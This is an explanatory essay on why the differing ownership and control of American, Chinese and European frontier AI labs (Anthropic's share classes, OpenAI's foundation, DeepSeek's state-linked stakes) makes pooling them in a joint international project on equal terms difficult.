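# Why different ownership of American, Chinese and European AI labs makes it hard to pool them on equal terms

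## What would it mean to pool AI labs on equal terms?

A frontier lab is a company, or a unit within one, that develops AI models at or near the most capable level. Examples include OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. Since 2023 a handful of researchers have proposed that rival countries put some or all of these labs under one jointly governed project, mostly because they fear where a race between the countries would lead. But the labs have very different owners. American labs belong to founders, investors and shareholders. Most Chinese labs are founder-led or listed companies, with some state money and party oversight. Europe has a few private firms alongside publicly funded computing centres. No government is negotiating such a merger, and so far the idea exists only in papers and articles.

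Pooling means putting labs, or their staff, models and computing power, under one jointly governed project. It comes in degrees. Two labs could share a data centre and otherwise go on competing. At the far end lies absorption, in which an existing lab becomes part of the project and stops operating independently. Owners would care a great deal about the difference. A lab that lends out some staff still has products to sell, while an absorbed lab has nothing left for its shareholders except what the project pays them. (Other designs exist too, such as an "Intelsat for AGI", after the international satellite consortium, and schemes for open investment.)

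Owning a lab, controlling it, and being able to promise it to somebody else are three different things. Ownership is the legal right to a company's equity and its profits. The Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that much of the pay at AI companies comes as equity. An engineer may therefore own a small share of a lab and have no say in what it trains.

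Control is the power to decide what a company does, whether or not that power comes from equity. A government can exercise it without owning shares. In 2026, for example, the US government took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks by applying export controls to them, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report by the Center for American Progress, a think tank.

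Delivery is a government's ability to make its labs do what it promised abroad. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American state broadcaster VOA that each government would first need a system at home requiring its major AI companies to report such incidents. Without that system, an official could promise warnings in good faith but never learn of an incident that called for one.

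### The joint lab and MAGIC

The most direct case for pooling is *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), by the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib. The paper starts from the danger that a race can lead to war, because a country that falls behind in developing a decisive military technology has a reason to attack before its rival finishes.

They think disarmament, the obvious alternative, would fail here. A state that builds fewer nuclear missiles can spend the money on housing or health care. With AI, the same model has both military and civilian uses, so a country that gave up the military uses would lose the civilian ones too. But a model is computer code and costs almost nothing to copy. If the leading side shares each new model with the other, neither falls behind and there is virtually no race.

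Pooling is hard to make credible because a country could hand over a second-rate model and hide a better one. Goldstein and Salib propose that the two countries jointly run the best lab in the world. As long as the lab stays the best, each country knows that having its models puts it at the frontier, without having to take the other's word for it.

The lab would combine the talent, knowledge and intellectual property of a leading American lab and a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Both governments would channel their AI investments into it. Its staff would train one base model and then adjust it into two versions, each suited to one country's politics and values. The two countries would split inference compute, the computing power that runs a finished model, roughly equally.

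That last item matters a lot because a country with ten times the chips can run ten times as many copies of the same model. It is not clear whether Goldstein and Salib mean to split only the lab's own machines or all the AI chips in the two countries. Their reasoning seems to require splitting all the chips, because a country with large data centres outside the lab could run extra copies there. Private companies own most of that hardware in the United States, so the American government would be promising to split property it doesn't own.

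Goldstein and Salib do not say how either government would obtain its lab, an omission that is forgivable in a short article but leaves out the question of ownership. They mention government funding and regulatory support, and add that frontier AI might eventually cost so much that it needs state-level investors anyway. But OpenAI's owners would have to agree to the merger, sell, or lose the company by force of law, and DeepSeek's owners would face the same choice under a different legal system. Goldstein and Salib also do not say whether the two companies would survive in some form alongside the joint lab, though a merger of staff, knowledge and intellectual property sounds very much like absorption.

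An earlier proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), went further. It described a single, highly secure facility, founded by treaty, that would be the only place in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Member states would share the benefits equitably. They would ban all other training runs above a suggested threshold of 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and have cloud providers enforce the ban. Belfield's figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI had already released, is about twenty times that, so the ban would have severely restricted the existing labs' ordinary business. The paper expressly set aside the question of political feasibility.

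MAGIC's ban closes a gap in Goldstein and Salib's later proposal to merge OpenAI and DeepSeek. The merger would leave every other lab free to overtake the joint one, and access to the joint lab would then no longer put both countries at the frontier. Goldstein and Salib rely on money and talent to keep their lab ahead. A ban would do this more reliably, if it held, but it would be far harder for the governments to deliver. Washington and Beijing would have to bind all of their labs and cloud companies, while the merger needs only one lab from each country.

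### Five tests of equal terms

Pooling AI labs on equal terms would mean that each party has comparable contributions, votes, benefits, duties and exit rights. Goldstein and Salib want each country to receive its "fair share" of the benefits, and Hausenloy and colleagues use similar language, but benefits are only one part of the bargain. The parties can bring different things, such as chips from one and engineers from another, provided that they can agree on what those things are worth.

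A third case is Belfield's own plan for a frontier AI partnership between the US government, its allies and the large Western technology companies, modelled on the F-35 fighter programme.

| Test | Goldstein and Salib's joint lab | Hausenloy and colleagues' MAGIC | Belfield's allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution: does each party put in something of comparable worth? | One leading lab from each country, plus both governments' AI investment | Collective support from member states; no formula for shares | Money, chips, talent and energy, in differing amounts |
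| Votes: does each party have a comparable say in decisions? | No rule | No rule | The US government decides; the others receive notice or give advice |
| Benefits: does each party get comparable use of the results? | A national version of each model and about half the inference compute | Equitable distribution among members | The United States has the greatest access |
| Duties: do comparable restrictions bind each party? | Both fund the lab; no ban on rival labs | Every member bans large training runs at home | Strict information security for all |
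| Exit: can each party leave on comparable conditions? | No rule | No rule | Allies and companies can withdraw at any time |

Belfield's deal does well on exit, because the allies could always withdraw, but fails on votes, because they would get none. He considers several voting rules, including unanimity, one vote per state, and votes that grow with a state's funding. He expects that Washington would not want any of them, because each risks either deadlock or the United States being outvoted. He thinks the freedom to leave would still give the allies some influence, since the United States would have to keep most of them reasonably satisfied. That may be right, but the computing clusters would be in the United States, and an ally that withdrew would presumably leave its share of the hardware behind.

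The two proposals that include China have no rules for voting or exit, and these are hard to add later. In a project with two parties, equal votes give each a veto, so the project still needs a way to settle disagreements about releasing a model. Because copying a model costs almost nothing, a party that leaves could take everything the lab has made so far and lose only access to its later work.

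The test of duties has already come up in diplomacy. Before the September 2026 talks, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV published a post demanding that the United States first prove that any rules it proposed were equally effective against its own companies. According to the Center for American Progress, the imbalance at that time favored Chinese labs, at least inside the United States, because the Trump administration had restricted releases by American labs but exempted Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download.

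### Belfield's objection

Belfield deliberately limits his partnership to allies. He writes that a joint project between the United States and China is "neither feasible nor desirable". People who favour pooling often point to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, or to the International Space Station, where rival states work together. Belfield answers that these are scientific projects with little military use, whereas frontier AI has a great deal and is arguably a vital strategic asset. He also considers the risks of espionage and model theft very high. He wrote this in September 2024, seven months before Goldstein and Salib's article, so he was responding to the general idea rather than their version of it.

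Goldstein and Salib can still reply to part of the objection. Belfield sees AI's military value as a reason to keep the rival out, while they see it as the reason to let the rival in, because they think the danger comes from one side having the technology alone. As for espionage, a government doesn't need to steal a model it already holds by agreement, and Goldstein and Salib count leaks as an advantage between rivals who want to advance together.

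This works for the shared model but less well for everything around it. Engineers in a joint lab would learn a good deal about the other country's chips and security practices, and about the research of labs that never joined, though neither government would have agreed to share any of this. Thieves from a third country would also remain a problem.

The reply also does little to improve feasibility. When Belfield compared private, national and allied projects on seven desirable properties, he ranked his own allied plan last for feasibility and private projects first, because several already exist. A project with an adversary would presumably be even less feasible.

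### Where diplomacy stands

American and Chinese officials held a dialogue on AI in September 2026, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. When Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, he and Donald Trump agreed to continue it as a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and to set up the incident channel. The next exchange was due by November, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

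The agenda is narrow. American officials went into the September talks wanting to discuss AI-directed cyberattacks, and had suggested asking labs in both countries to police themselves. Experts who spoke to VOA after the summit expected the two governments to work on incident notification, but not to discuss technological cooperation. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, described the programme in a speech on 10 November, covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted to guard against shared risks and misunderstandings, exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, and have a direct line for serious incidents.

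Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the summit of APEC, the forum of Pacific Rim economies. The meeting produced statements of intent on AI. Xi called for closer communication and coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told reporters the next day that they would create "joint guardrails". He gave no details of their content and no date for negotiating them, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted.

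Bessent added that both leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. That would be the trip's most definite result, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks contains it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how it would check compliance.

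Neither side has announced anything about building models together, and American policy is moving away from sharing computing power. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said after the trip that American labs needed to keep their technological lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. To split inference compute equally, as Goldstein and Salib propose, Washington would have to reverse both policies.

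## Who owns and controls the leading American labs?

No government owns the leading American AI labs, and most of them are now on the stock market, either directly or through a parent company. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and Meta runs its own AI unit. Both parent companies listed their shares years ago. xAI, Elon Musk's lab, is now part of his rocket company SpaceX, which went public in June 2026. Anthropic followed on 19 November. Only OpenAI is neither listed nor part of a listed company.

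These listings spread ownership among very many people, many of whom hold shares through funds. But a few people kept control, mainly because founders held on to shares with extra votes.

| Lab | Main holders | Who holds the votes | Listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon (about 14%), Alphabet (about 13%), the seven founders, funds, staff and public investors | The founders have 50.1% of general votes; a trust elects most directors | Nasdaq, since November 2026 |
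| OpenAI | Microsoft (about 27%) and the OpenAI Foundation (about 26%), both as of October 2025; staff and other investors | The OpenAI Foundation appoints the board | Unlisted, with no listing planned before 2027 |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet owns all of it | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Alphabet's co-founders | Through Alphabet |
| Meta's AI unit | Meta owns all of it | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder | Through Meta |
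| xAI | SpaceX owns all of it | Elon Musk | Through SpaceX, since June 2026 |

### Labs inside larger companies

Page and Brin own most of a class of Alphabet shares that carry ten votes each, which has long given them a slim majority of the votes with a much smaller share of the equity. Zuckerberg controls Meta in the same way. In October 2026 Meta announced that it would give its shareholders new shares with no votes, to preserve his control, and a shareholder promptly sued. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) predicts that Meta will do better in court than another company that tried the same thing, because Meta's charter already gives Zuckerberg the votes. SpaceX's listing likewise concentrated power in Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

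None of these three labs has outside shareholders of its own, so anyone setting up a joint project would have to bargain with the parent companies. A parent's board could probably sell its AI unit without asking shareholders. Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, requires a shareholder vote when a company sells all or nearly all of its assets, and one AI unit is much less than that. Separating the unit from the rest of the business would be harder, since Google DeepMind's models, for example, run inside Google's products and on Google's machines.

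### OpenAI

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, and a non-profit still controls it. In October 2025 it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion and held 27%, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*. Both percentages have probably fallen since, because OpenAI has sold more shares.

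The reorganisation left Microsoft with slightly more equity than the foundation but far less control. Anyone who wanted OpenAI for a joint project would have to persuade the foundation first. They would probably also have to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in those states and reached agreements with OpenAI before the reorganisation. Those terms may change. One observer told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to modify them should its structure hinder a listing at a reasonable valuation.

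OpenAI disclosed in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, the document that describes a company to buyers of its shares. It has since postponed the listing, and gave growing doubts about the safety of AI models as one of its reasons, according to Deutschlandfunk's *KI-Software Claude* (2026). *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*, by Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, reported that OpenAI does not plan to go public before 2027.

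### Anthropic

Anthropic's arrangements are more elaborate. Anthropic and its founders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in the company's initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public (Anthropic, 2026). That is only about 8% of the company. The buyers received Class A shares, which carry one vote each. The public could not buy any of the four other classes of common stock (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

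Anthropic's most powerful share class is Class F, which consists of a single share. It is held by Founder LLC, whose members are Anthropic's seven co-founders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and all the Class A shares together carry the other 49.9%. Issuing more Class A shares does not reduce the 50.1%. Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four can decide how to cast the Class F votes. If no majority agrees, those votes are generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

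The founders' economic interest is much smaller than their voting power. Counting every share and option that could eventually exist, each owns about 1.3% of Anthropic, or roughly 9% for all seven. These holdings include Class A shares, whose votes probably give the founders another tenth of the total vote on top of the 50.1%.

The founders' control is recent. Legal 500's lawyer compared the seven drafts of Anthropic's prospectus and found no founder share in the first one. At that stage, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had control. It was designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The Trust still holds the single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove most of Anthropic's directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. The founders normally elect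 the remaining directors, so they can win an ordinary shareholder vote and still face a board whose majority they did not choose.

It is harder to say who would win an open conflict between the two. Fortune reported that before the IPO, a supermajority of investors could terminate the Trust. Under the new structure, employees other than the founders hold Class E shares, which let them vote on a narrow set of protections. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the AI writer Mowshowitz reviews the prospectus and concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

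The founders' control has no fixed end date, but it lasts only while enough of them stay. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that if fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the Class F and Class E shares without payment. The Trust would then hold the most power in the company. If a government spent several years negotiating over Anthropic, control could pass from the founders to the Trust before the talks ended.

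#### Amazon and Alphabet

Anthropic's two largest outside shareholders, Amazon and Alphabet, have almost no votes. They hold Class N shares, which carry votes only where the law requires it. These shares normally become Class A shares only when sold to an unconnected buyer.

Amazon owns about 14.4% of Anthropic and Alphabet about 13.4%, based on reported share counts. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) put their holdings at 1.92 billion and 1.79 billion shares at the final offering price. Anthropic had about 13.2 billion shares after the main sale, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026), and the underwriting banks then bought 147 million more. The decimals are rough because Freedom Bunker is a blog and the reported holdings are rounded. Counting all possible future shares lowers the stakes to about 11% and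 10%. Press reports before the listing gave 14.7% and 13.7%, but those figures assumed a smaller offering at a price in the middle of the advertised range of $70 to $78.

Amazon could own considerably more. It also holds notes, a form of loan that it can convert into shares, and converting all of them would have raised its stake to 23.8% on the terms announced before the final pricing. It has kept an ownership cap of 12% instead, as Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) reported. (The cap presumably counts possible future shares, since Amazon already owns more than 12% of the existing ones.)

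Both companies have influence over Anthropic beyond their shares. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 sales through their cloud services. Anthropic also depends on them for computing power and competes with them in AI. Other rivals have financial ties to Anthropic too. Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI, joined a $26 billion private sale of Anthropic shares that accompanied the IPO. SpaceX, which owns xAI, rents computing capacity to Anthropic, according to Anthropic's May 2026 funding announcement, carried by Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC (2026). Moving one American lab into a joint project would therefore affect the finances of several others.

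### Who would have to agree to transfer Anthropic?

Suppose the American and Chinese governments had founded Goldstein and Salib's joint lab, and it offered to buy all of Anthropic. If nobody were forced to accept, the sale would need the following consents, in roughly this order.

1. The board of directors would have to approve it. Delaware law requires this before shareholders vote on a merger or on a sale of nearly all the company's assets. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, like OpenAI, so its directors must also consider the people whom the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. That would make it easier for them to defend a sale at less than the highest possible price.

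2. The Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to go along with it. Its consent is a practical matter more than a legal one, since the Trust could remove directors who tried to sell the company against its wishes.

3. Four of the seven founders would have to vote for it through Founder LLC. Delaware law asks for a majority of the votes, and the Class F share supplies one by itself, unless Anthropic's charter sets a higher bar for this kind of sale.

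4. Employees who hold Class E shares would have to agree if the terms touched the protections on which they vote. A sale that also removed or weakened the Trust might well do so.

5. Amazon, Alphabet and other suppliers and lenders would have to accept a new customer or debtor wherever their contracts give them that right, as large contracts often do. This gives the two big shareholders a say that their shares do not.

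6. Government agencies would have to clear it. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews purchases that give foreigners control of American businesses, and competition authorities in several countries might want to examine a deal of this size. Chinese engineers would probably need export licences to work on the models, too. Washington is a sponsor of the project in this example, so its own agencies would presumably agree, at least while the same administration was in office.

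7. Each member of staff would have to decide whether to come. Anthropic's owners can sell its code and computers, but its researchers are free to resign, and Goldstein and Salib's plan depends heavily on their talent and knowledge.

Anthropic's ordinary shareholders would decide the vote on a sale only if the founders failed to reach a majority among themselves, so the listing did not add thousands of people whose agreement a buyer needs. A majority of the board and four founders could approve the sale if the Trust did not intervene, and four founders could also stop it. Anthropic warned investors that its structure could make an unwanted merger or takeover bid more difficult, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

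Shareholders would still need to be paid, and the listing matters more here. At the offer price, Anthropic's existing shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, excluding options and unconverted notes. A joint project that offered much less would invite lawsuits from shareholders, who could check the market price on any trading day. Legal 500's lawyer observes that in Delaware any step that affects a founder's control now leads to litigation, and selling the company to two governments would affect it. The project could pay partly in its own shares, but then it would have private shareholders, which Goldstein and Salib do not mention in their plan.

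### Foreign governments as shareholders

Foreign governments already provide some of the money behind American labs. Singapore's state fund, GIC, has invested more than $4.5 billion in Anthropic, according to Bloomberg figures in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. Under30CEO's *Anthropic IPO Prices Above Range in a Record Offering* estimates that GIC owns about 1% of the company. Qatar's state fund, the Qatar Investment Authority, joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round of September 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation*.

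Gulf states have also backed its competitors. MGX, an investment company created by Abu Dhabi, joined OpenAI's funding round of October 2024. Two months later xAI named MGX and the Qatari and Omani state funds among its investors. When SpaceX took over xAI, it paid in its own shares, so those funds became SpaceX shareholders.

The full extent of this money is hard to establish. Anthropic's prospectus names Amazon and Alphabet as its only large outside holders, and leaves out investors that own less than 5% and sold nothing in the offering. A fund could therefore own 1%, worth about $11 billion, without being named. Stakes of that size bring little control over Anthropic, where even Amazon has no ordinary vote. But their owners would expect compensation if a joint project absorbed the lab, so some of what the United States paid for the company would go to governments outside the project.

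### A stake for the US government?

The US government has no reported shareholding in any of the five labs, though this could change. OpenAI has reportedly offered it a stake of about 5%, but neither side has announced a deal. Donald Trump has said "I might" about taking stakes in AI companies. Anthropic had held no talks about a government stake, according to one report.

The likely model is the US government's stake in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the government took about 10% of the company in return for subsidies it had promised but mostly not yet paid. It received no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters.

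On those terms, 5% of OpenAI would give Washington a share of the profits but almost no say in what the company does. The OpenAI Foundation would still appoint the directors. To commit OpenAI to a joint project, Washington would have to rely on the law, contracts or pressure, much as it would without the shares. But a Chinese negotiator might read the stake as a sign that the American government now backed the company, which could create expectations abroad that Washington had no power to meet.

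## How much of China's AI labs does the state own?

The Chinese state owns about 5% of DeepSeek, the country's most valuable AI start-up, counting stakes held by state-owned companies as well as government funds. It has been a more important investor in some smaller labs, such as StepFun, and owns very little of Alibaba, Tencent or ByteDance. The Chinese state therefore owns more of its country's labs than the American government does of America's, but not nearly enough to hand one over to a joint project as its own property.

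State-linked capital is money from the state, state-owned enterprises, or funds they finance. Some of it comes directly from large companies such as China Mobile. Much of the rest passes through government guidance funds, which makes it hard to trace.

### How a guidance fund works

A government guidance fund is a Chinese public fund that invests in firms or other funds to steer private money towards policy goals. Most are limited partnerships, in which a general partner manages the fund and limited partners supply most of the money but stay out of management.

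Suppose a city wants more AI companies. The details vary, but a typical fund would work roughly like this:

1. The city's finance bureau, or a company that the city owns, pays 10 billion yuan into a parent fund.

2. The parent fund promises 300 million yuan to a smaller fund (a sub-fund) run by a private investment firm. The firm must raise another 700 million from companies, insurers, rich individuals or other governments.

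3. In return, the sub-fund must invest some multiple of the city's money locally. At 1.5 times, that would be 450 million yuan. A company from elsewhere can often qualify by opening a local subsidiary.

4. The investment firm chooses the companies. Say it buys 5% of an AI start-up. The city supplied 30% of the sub-fund, so its indirect interest in the start-up is 30% of 5%, or 1.5%.

5. After seven to ten years the sub-fund sells its shares and pays out the proceeds. The city may give up part of its profit to reward the other investors.

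The city gets reports and a share of the profits. It often gets a seat on an advisory committee too, or a veto over investments that break the fund's rules. It doesn't get a vote in the start-up, because the investment firm votes the sub-fund's shares. To get a vote, a government has to buy shares in the start-up directly, which some funds also do.

Luong, Arnold and Murphy (2021) described the early years of this system in *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds*, a study of Chinese-language documents for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington. By early 2020 Chinese officials had set up 1,741 guidance funds with a combined target of 11 trillion yuan, but the funds had raised only 4.76 trillion, so a fund's announced size is a poor guide to what it can spend. In January 2025 China's cabinet told local governments not to create funds to lure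 companies, and encouraged them to lower or drop the local investment conditions.

Local state money has been important to Zhipu, a Beijing lab that grew out of Tsinghua University. In March 2025 Zhipu raised more than 1 billion yuan from investors that included a fund of Hangzhou's state-owned City Investment Group, according to HotNews.ro's *Unul dintre „tigrii AI” chinezești obține o finanțare uriașă*, which drew on Reuters. Zhipu said it would use the money partly to serve businesses in Zhejiang, the province around Hangzhou, which sounds a lot like a condition of the local investment. State-owned companies in Zhuhai and Chengdu also invested in Zhipu that month, and a state-backed investor from Beijing's Zhongguancun technology district had invested the previous December.

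Such promises would complicate a merger. The organisers of a joint project would probably want to move a lab's researchers to one secure site, perhaps abroad, and each city would then lose the offices and customers it had invested to attract. Beijing could overrule the cities, but it might have to compensate them.

#### The national funds

The National AI Industry Investment Fund started in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan. Most of the money came from China's third national semiconductor fund, whose largest shareholder is the Ministry of Finance. Two months later, the head of China's economic planning agency announced a national venture capital guidance fund for advanced technology, which he expected to bring in about $138 billion (Nover, *China announces a state-backed AI fund*).

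Sixty billion yuan, about $9 billion, could fund many young start-ups, but DeepSeek alone raised much more than that in 2026.

### DeepSeek's two funding rounds

Until 2026, DeepSeek got most of its money from High-Flyer, the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng. In April 2026, Liang held an 84.29% economic interest in DeepSeek and all of its votes, according to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek增資 創辦人梁文鋒持股從1％飆至34％*.

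DeepSeek's first outside funding round closed in June and raised about 51 billion yuan, including 20 billion from Liang, 10 billion from Tencent and 5 billion from the battery maker CATL. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*, citing The Information, reports that outside investors had to put their money into a limited partnership that Liang managed. They got no votes in DeepSeek and could not sell for five years.

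The National AI Industry Investment Fund was the only exception. It bought its shares in DeepSeek directly, kept its voting rights and was free to sell. But it paid only about 980 million yuan, although it had at one point planned to lead the round, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint.

#### The arithmetic

The fund's share of DeepSeek is its payment divided by the value of the whole company, including the new money. A luggage maker, Anhui Korrun, supplied the best evidence of that value. One of its subsidiaries had invested in a fund that paid 2.90 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265% of DeepSeek, which implies a total of 350.88 billion, as Baptista (2026) reported. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) treated the figure as including the new money. So after the first round the fund owned:

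0.98 ÷ 350.88 = 0.28%

A source cited in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) said DeepSeek was worth about 400 billion yuan, which would make the stake 0.25%.

The second round, in the autumn, raised 105.5 billion yuan, or about $15.8 billion. State-owned investors supplied 27% of it, up from 2% in the first round, according to The Information's figures in 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). That is a share of the money raised, and converting it to a share of the company requires the company's new value.

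Most reports put this at 615.5 billion yuan. China's company register suggests slightly less. DeepSeek's registered capital rose by 21.1%, and 105.5 billion is 21.1% of 500 billion, which is what investors thought the company was worth before the round, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek doubles funding round to 100bn yuan as valuation holds steady*. Adding the new money gives 605.5 billion, or roughly $90 billion. On that basis the second round gave state-owned investors:

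0.27 × 105.5 ÷ 605.5 = 4.7%

Using 615.5 billion gives 4.6%, so the discrepancy makes little difference. The new shares also diluted the national fund's first stake from 0.28% to 0.23%. The total is about 4.9%, close to the 5% stake that OpenAI has reportedly offered the US government.

#### Checking the 27%

The 27% comes from one news organisation's sources, and DeepSeek has confirmed none of the figures. But the company register names the 31 investors in the partnership that DeepSeek used for the second round, and *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) lists their shares of the partnership. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reports that the partnership owns 17.265% of DeepSeek. Multiplying an investor's share of the partnership by 17.265% gives its share of DeepSeek.

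| State-linked investor | Second-round money (billion yuan) | Share of DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 8.0 | 1.32% |
| CITIC Securities | 8.0 | 1.32% |
| Fund linked to China Life, an insurer | 5.0 | 0.83% |
| China Telecom | 3.0 | 0.50% |
| Two vehicles linked to CICC, an investment bank | 2.0 | 0.33% |
| Fund linked to SMIC, a chipmaker | 1.7 | 0.28% |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 1.0 | 0.39%, from both rounds |
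| Total | 28.7 | about 5% |

The 28.7 billion yuan is 27% of the round, so the register supports The Information's figure. (Leaving out the SMIC fund, whose parent has many private shareholders, would lower it to just under 26%.)

The partnership's list of members does not show the national fund's second investment. The partnership bought almost all the new shares, and the remainder is 0.16% of DeepSeek, worth about 980 million yuan. 智东西 reported that the fund had invested the same amount again, so the fund very probably bought its shares directly both times and has voting rights on both stakes.

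#### Who votes

The other state-linked investors in the table have no votes in DeepSeek. Hangzhou Chengce manages the partnerships from both rounds, and *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026) found from the register that Liang owns 99% of it. The partnerships have the same legal form as the sub-fund in the example above. China Mobile and China Telecom put in money without managing it, like the city in that example, but here the manager is Liang, the founder of the company they are investing in.

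Liang's own economic interest in DeepSeek is still about 67%, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权*. If votes follow registered capital, he controls more than 99% of them and the national fund has the remaining 0.4%. He has much firmer control of his company than Anthropic's founders have of theirs.

Some of the investors tried to win better conditions through the investment firms but heard that nothing was negotiable, 杨 reported. The investors also received little information about DeepSeek. One state-owned investor stayed out because its rules did not allow it to invest through such a structure.

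The national fund's direct stake is too small to outvote anyone, but Chinese company law lets direct shareholders in this kind of company read the minutes of shareholder meetings and ask to inspect the accounts. The members of Liang's partnership get only the information their contract guarantees and whatever else he chooses to give them.

For a joint project, this means Liang would decide whether to sell DeepSeek, unless the state forced him, and he would receive about two-thirds of the price. Buying the 95% that the state doesn't own would cost Beijing about 575 billion yuan at the second-round valuation, nearly ten times the size of the national AI fund. Beijing could pay less, or nothing, by using its power over private owners, but it would then be contributing a seized company, while Washington might be contributing one it had bought at the market price.

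### The other Chinese labs

The state's stake in DeepSeek is unusually easy to work out because nearly all of the state's money came in a single funding round with a public list of partners. The state-linked share of the other labs is less certain.

| Lab | State-linked share | Founder or parent control | Listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | A minority, spread over funds from Beijing, Hangzhou and other cities | A group around the founders is the largest shareholder | Hong Kong, since January 2026 |
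| MiniMax | Small | Founder Yan Junjie, through shares with extra votes | Hong Kong, since January 2026 |
| Moonshot | Uncertain; the best-known backers are private companies | Founder Yang Zhilin runs it; Alibaba has a large stake | Unlisted |
| StepFun | Considerable, with Shanghai's state funds prominent; total uncertain | Run by its founder, Jiang Daxin | Unlisted when it raised money in January 2026 |
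| Alibaba | Very small | A partnership of senior managers nominates most directors | New York and Hong Kong |
| Tencent | Very small | Run by co-founder Ma Huateng; Prosus, a Dutch-listed company, owns more than a fifth | Hong Kong |
| ByteDance | Little or none of the parent company | Founder Zhang Yiming | Unlisted |

StepFun and Zhipu have taken the most state money relative to their size. Shanghai's main state investment company led a StepFun round in December 2024, and a fund it manages joined another in January 2026, alongside China Life's private equity arm and funds from two Shanghai districts. But these are separate public bodies with different interests, and if each held a few per cent, none could sell the lab on its own.

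Moonshot, by contrast, got much of its early money from Alibaba, which bought about 36% in early 2024. That share has probably fallen, because Moonshot has since sold a good deal of new equity. Its last completed round valued it at $35 billion, and it was preparing another at $50 billion before a listing, according to City News Service's *DeepSeek Nears Massive 100 Billion Yuan Funding Round*.

Foreigners own much more of the largest Chinese technology companies than the state does. ByteDance has said that about 60% of it belongs to global institutional investors, including the American firms General Atlantic and Susquehanna. If China contributed ByteDance's AI unit to a joint project and the project paid for it, some of the payment would go to shareholders in the United States, so it would be hard to call the unit a purely Chinese contribution.

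Chinese labs also own stakes in one another, much as American ones do. Tencent, which trains its own models, has put 20 billion yuan into DeepSeek. That bought about 4% of the company at the prices of the two rounds, nearly as much as all the state-linked investors combined. Tencent has also invested in Moonshot, MiniMax, Zhipu and StepFun.

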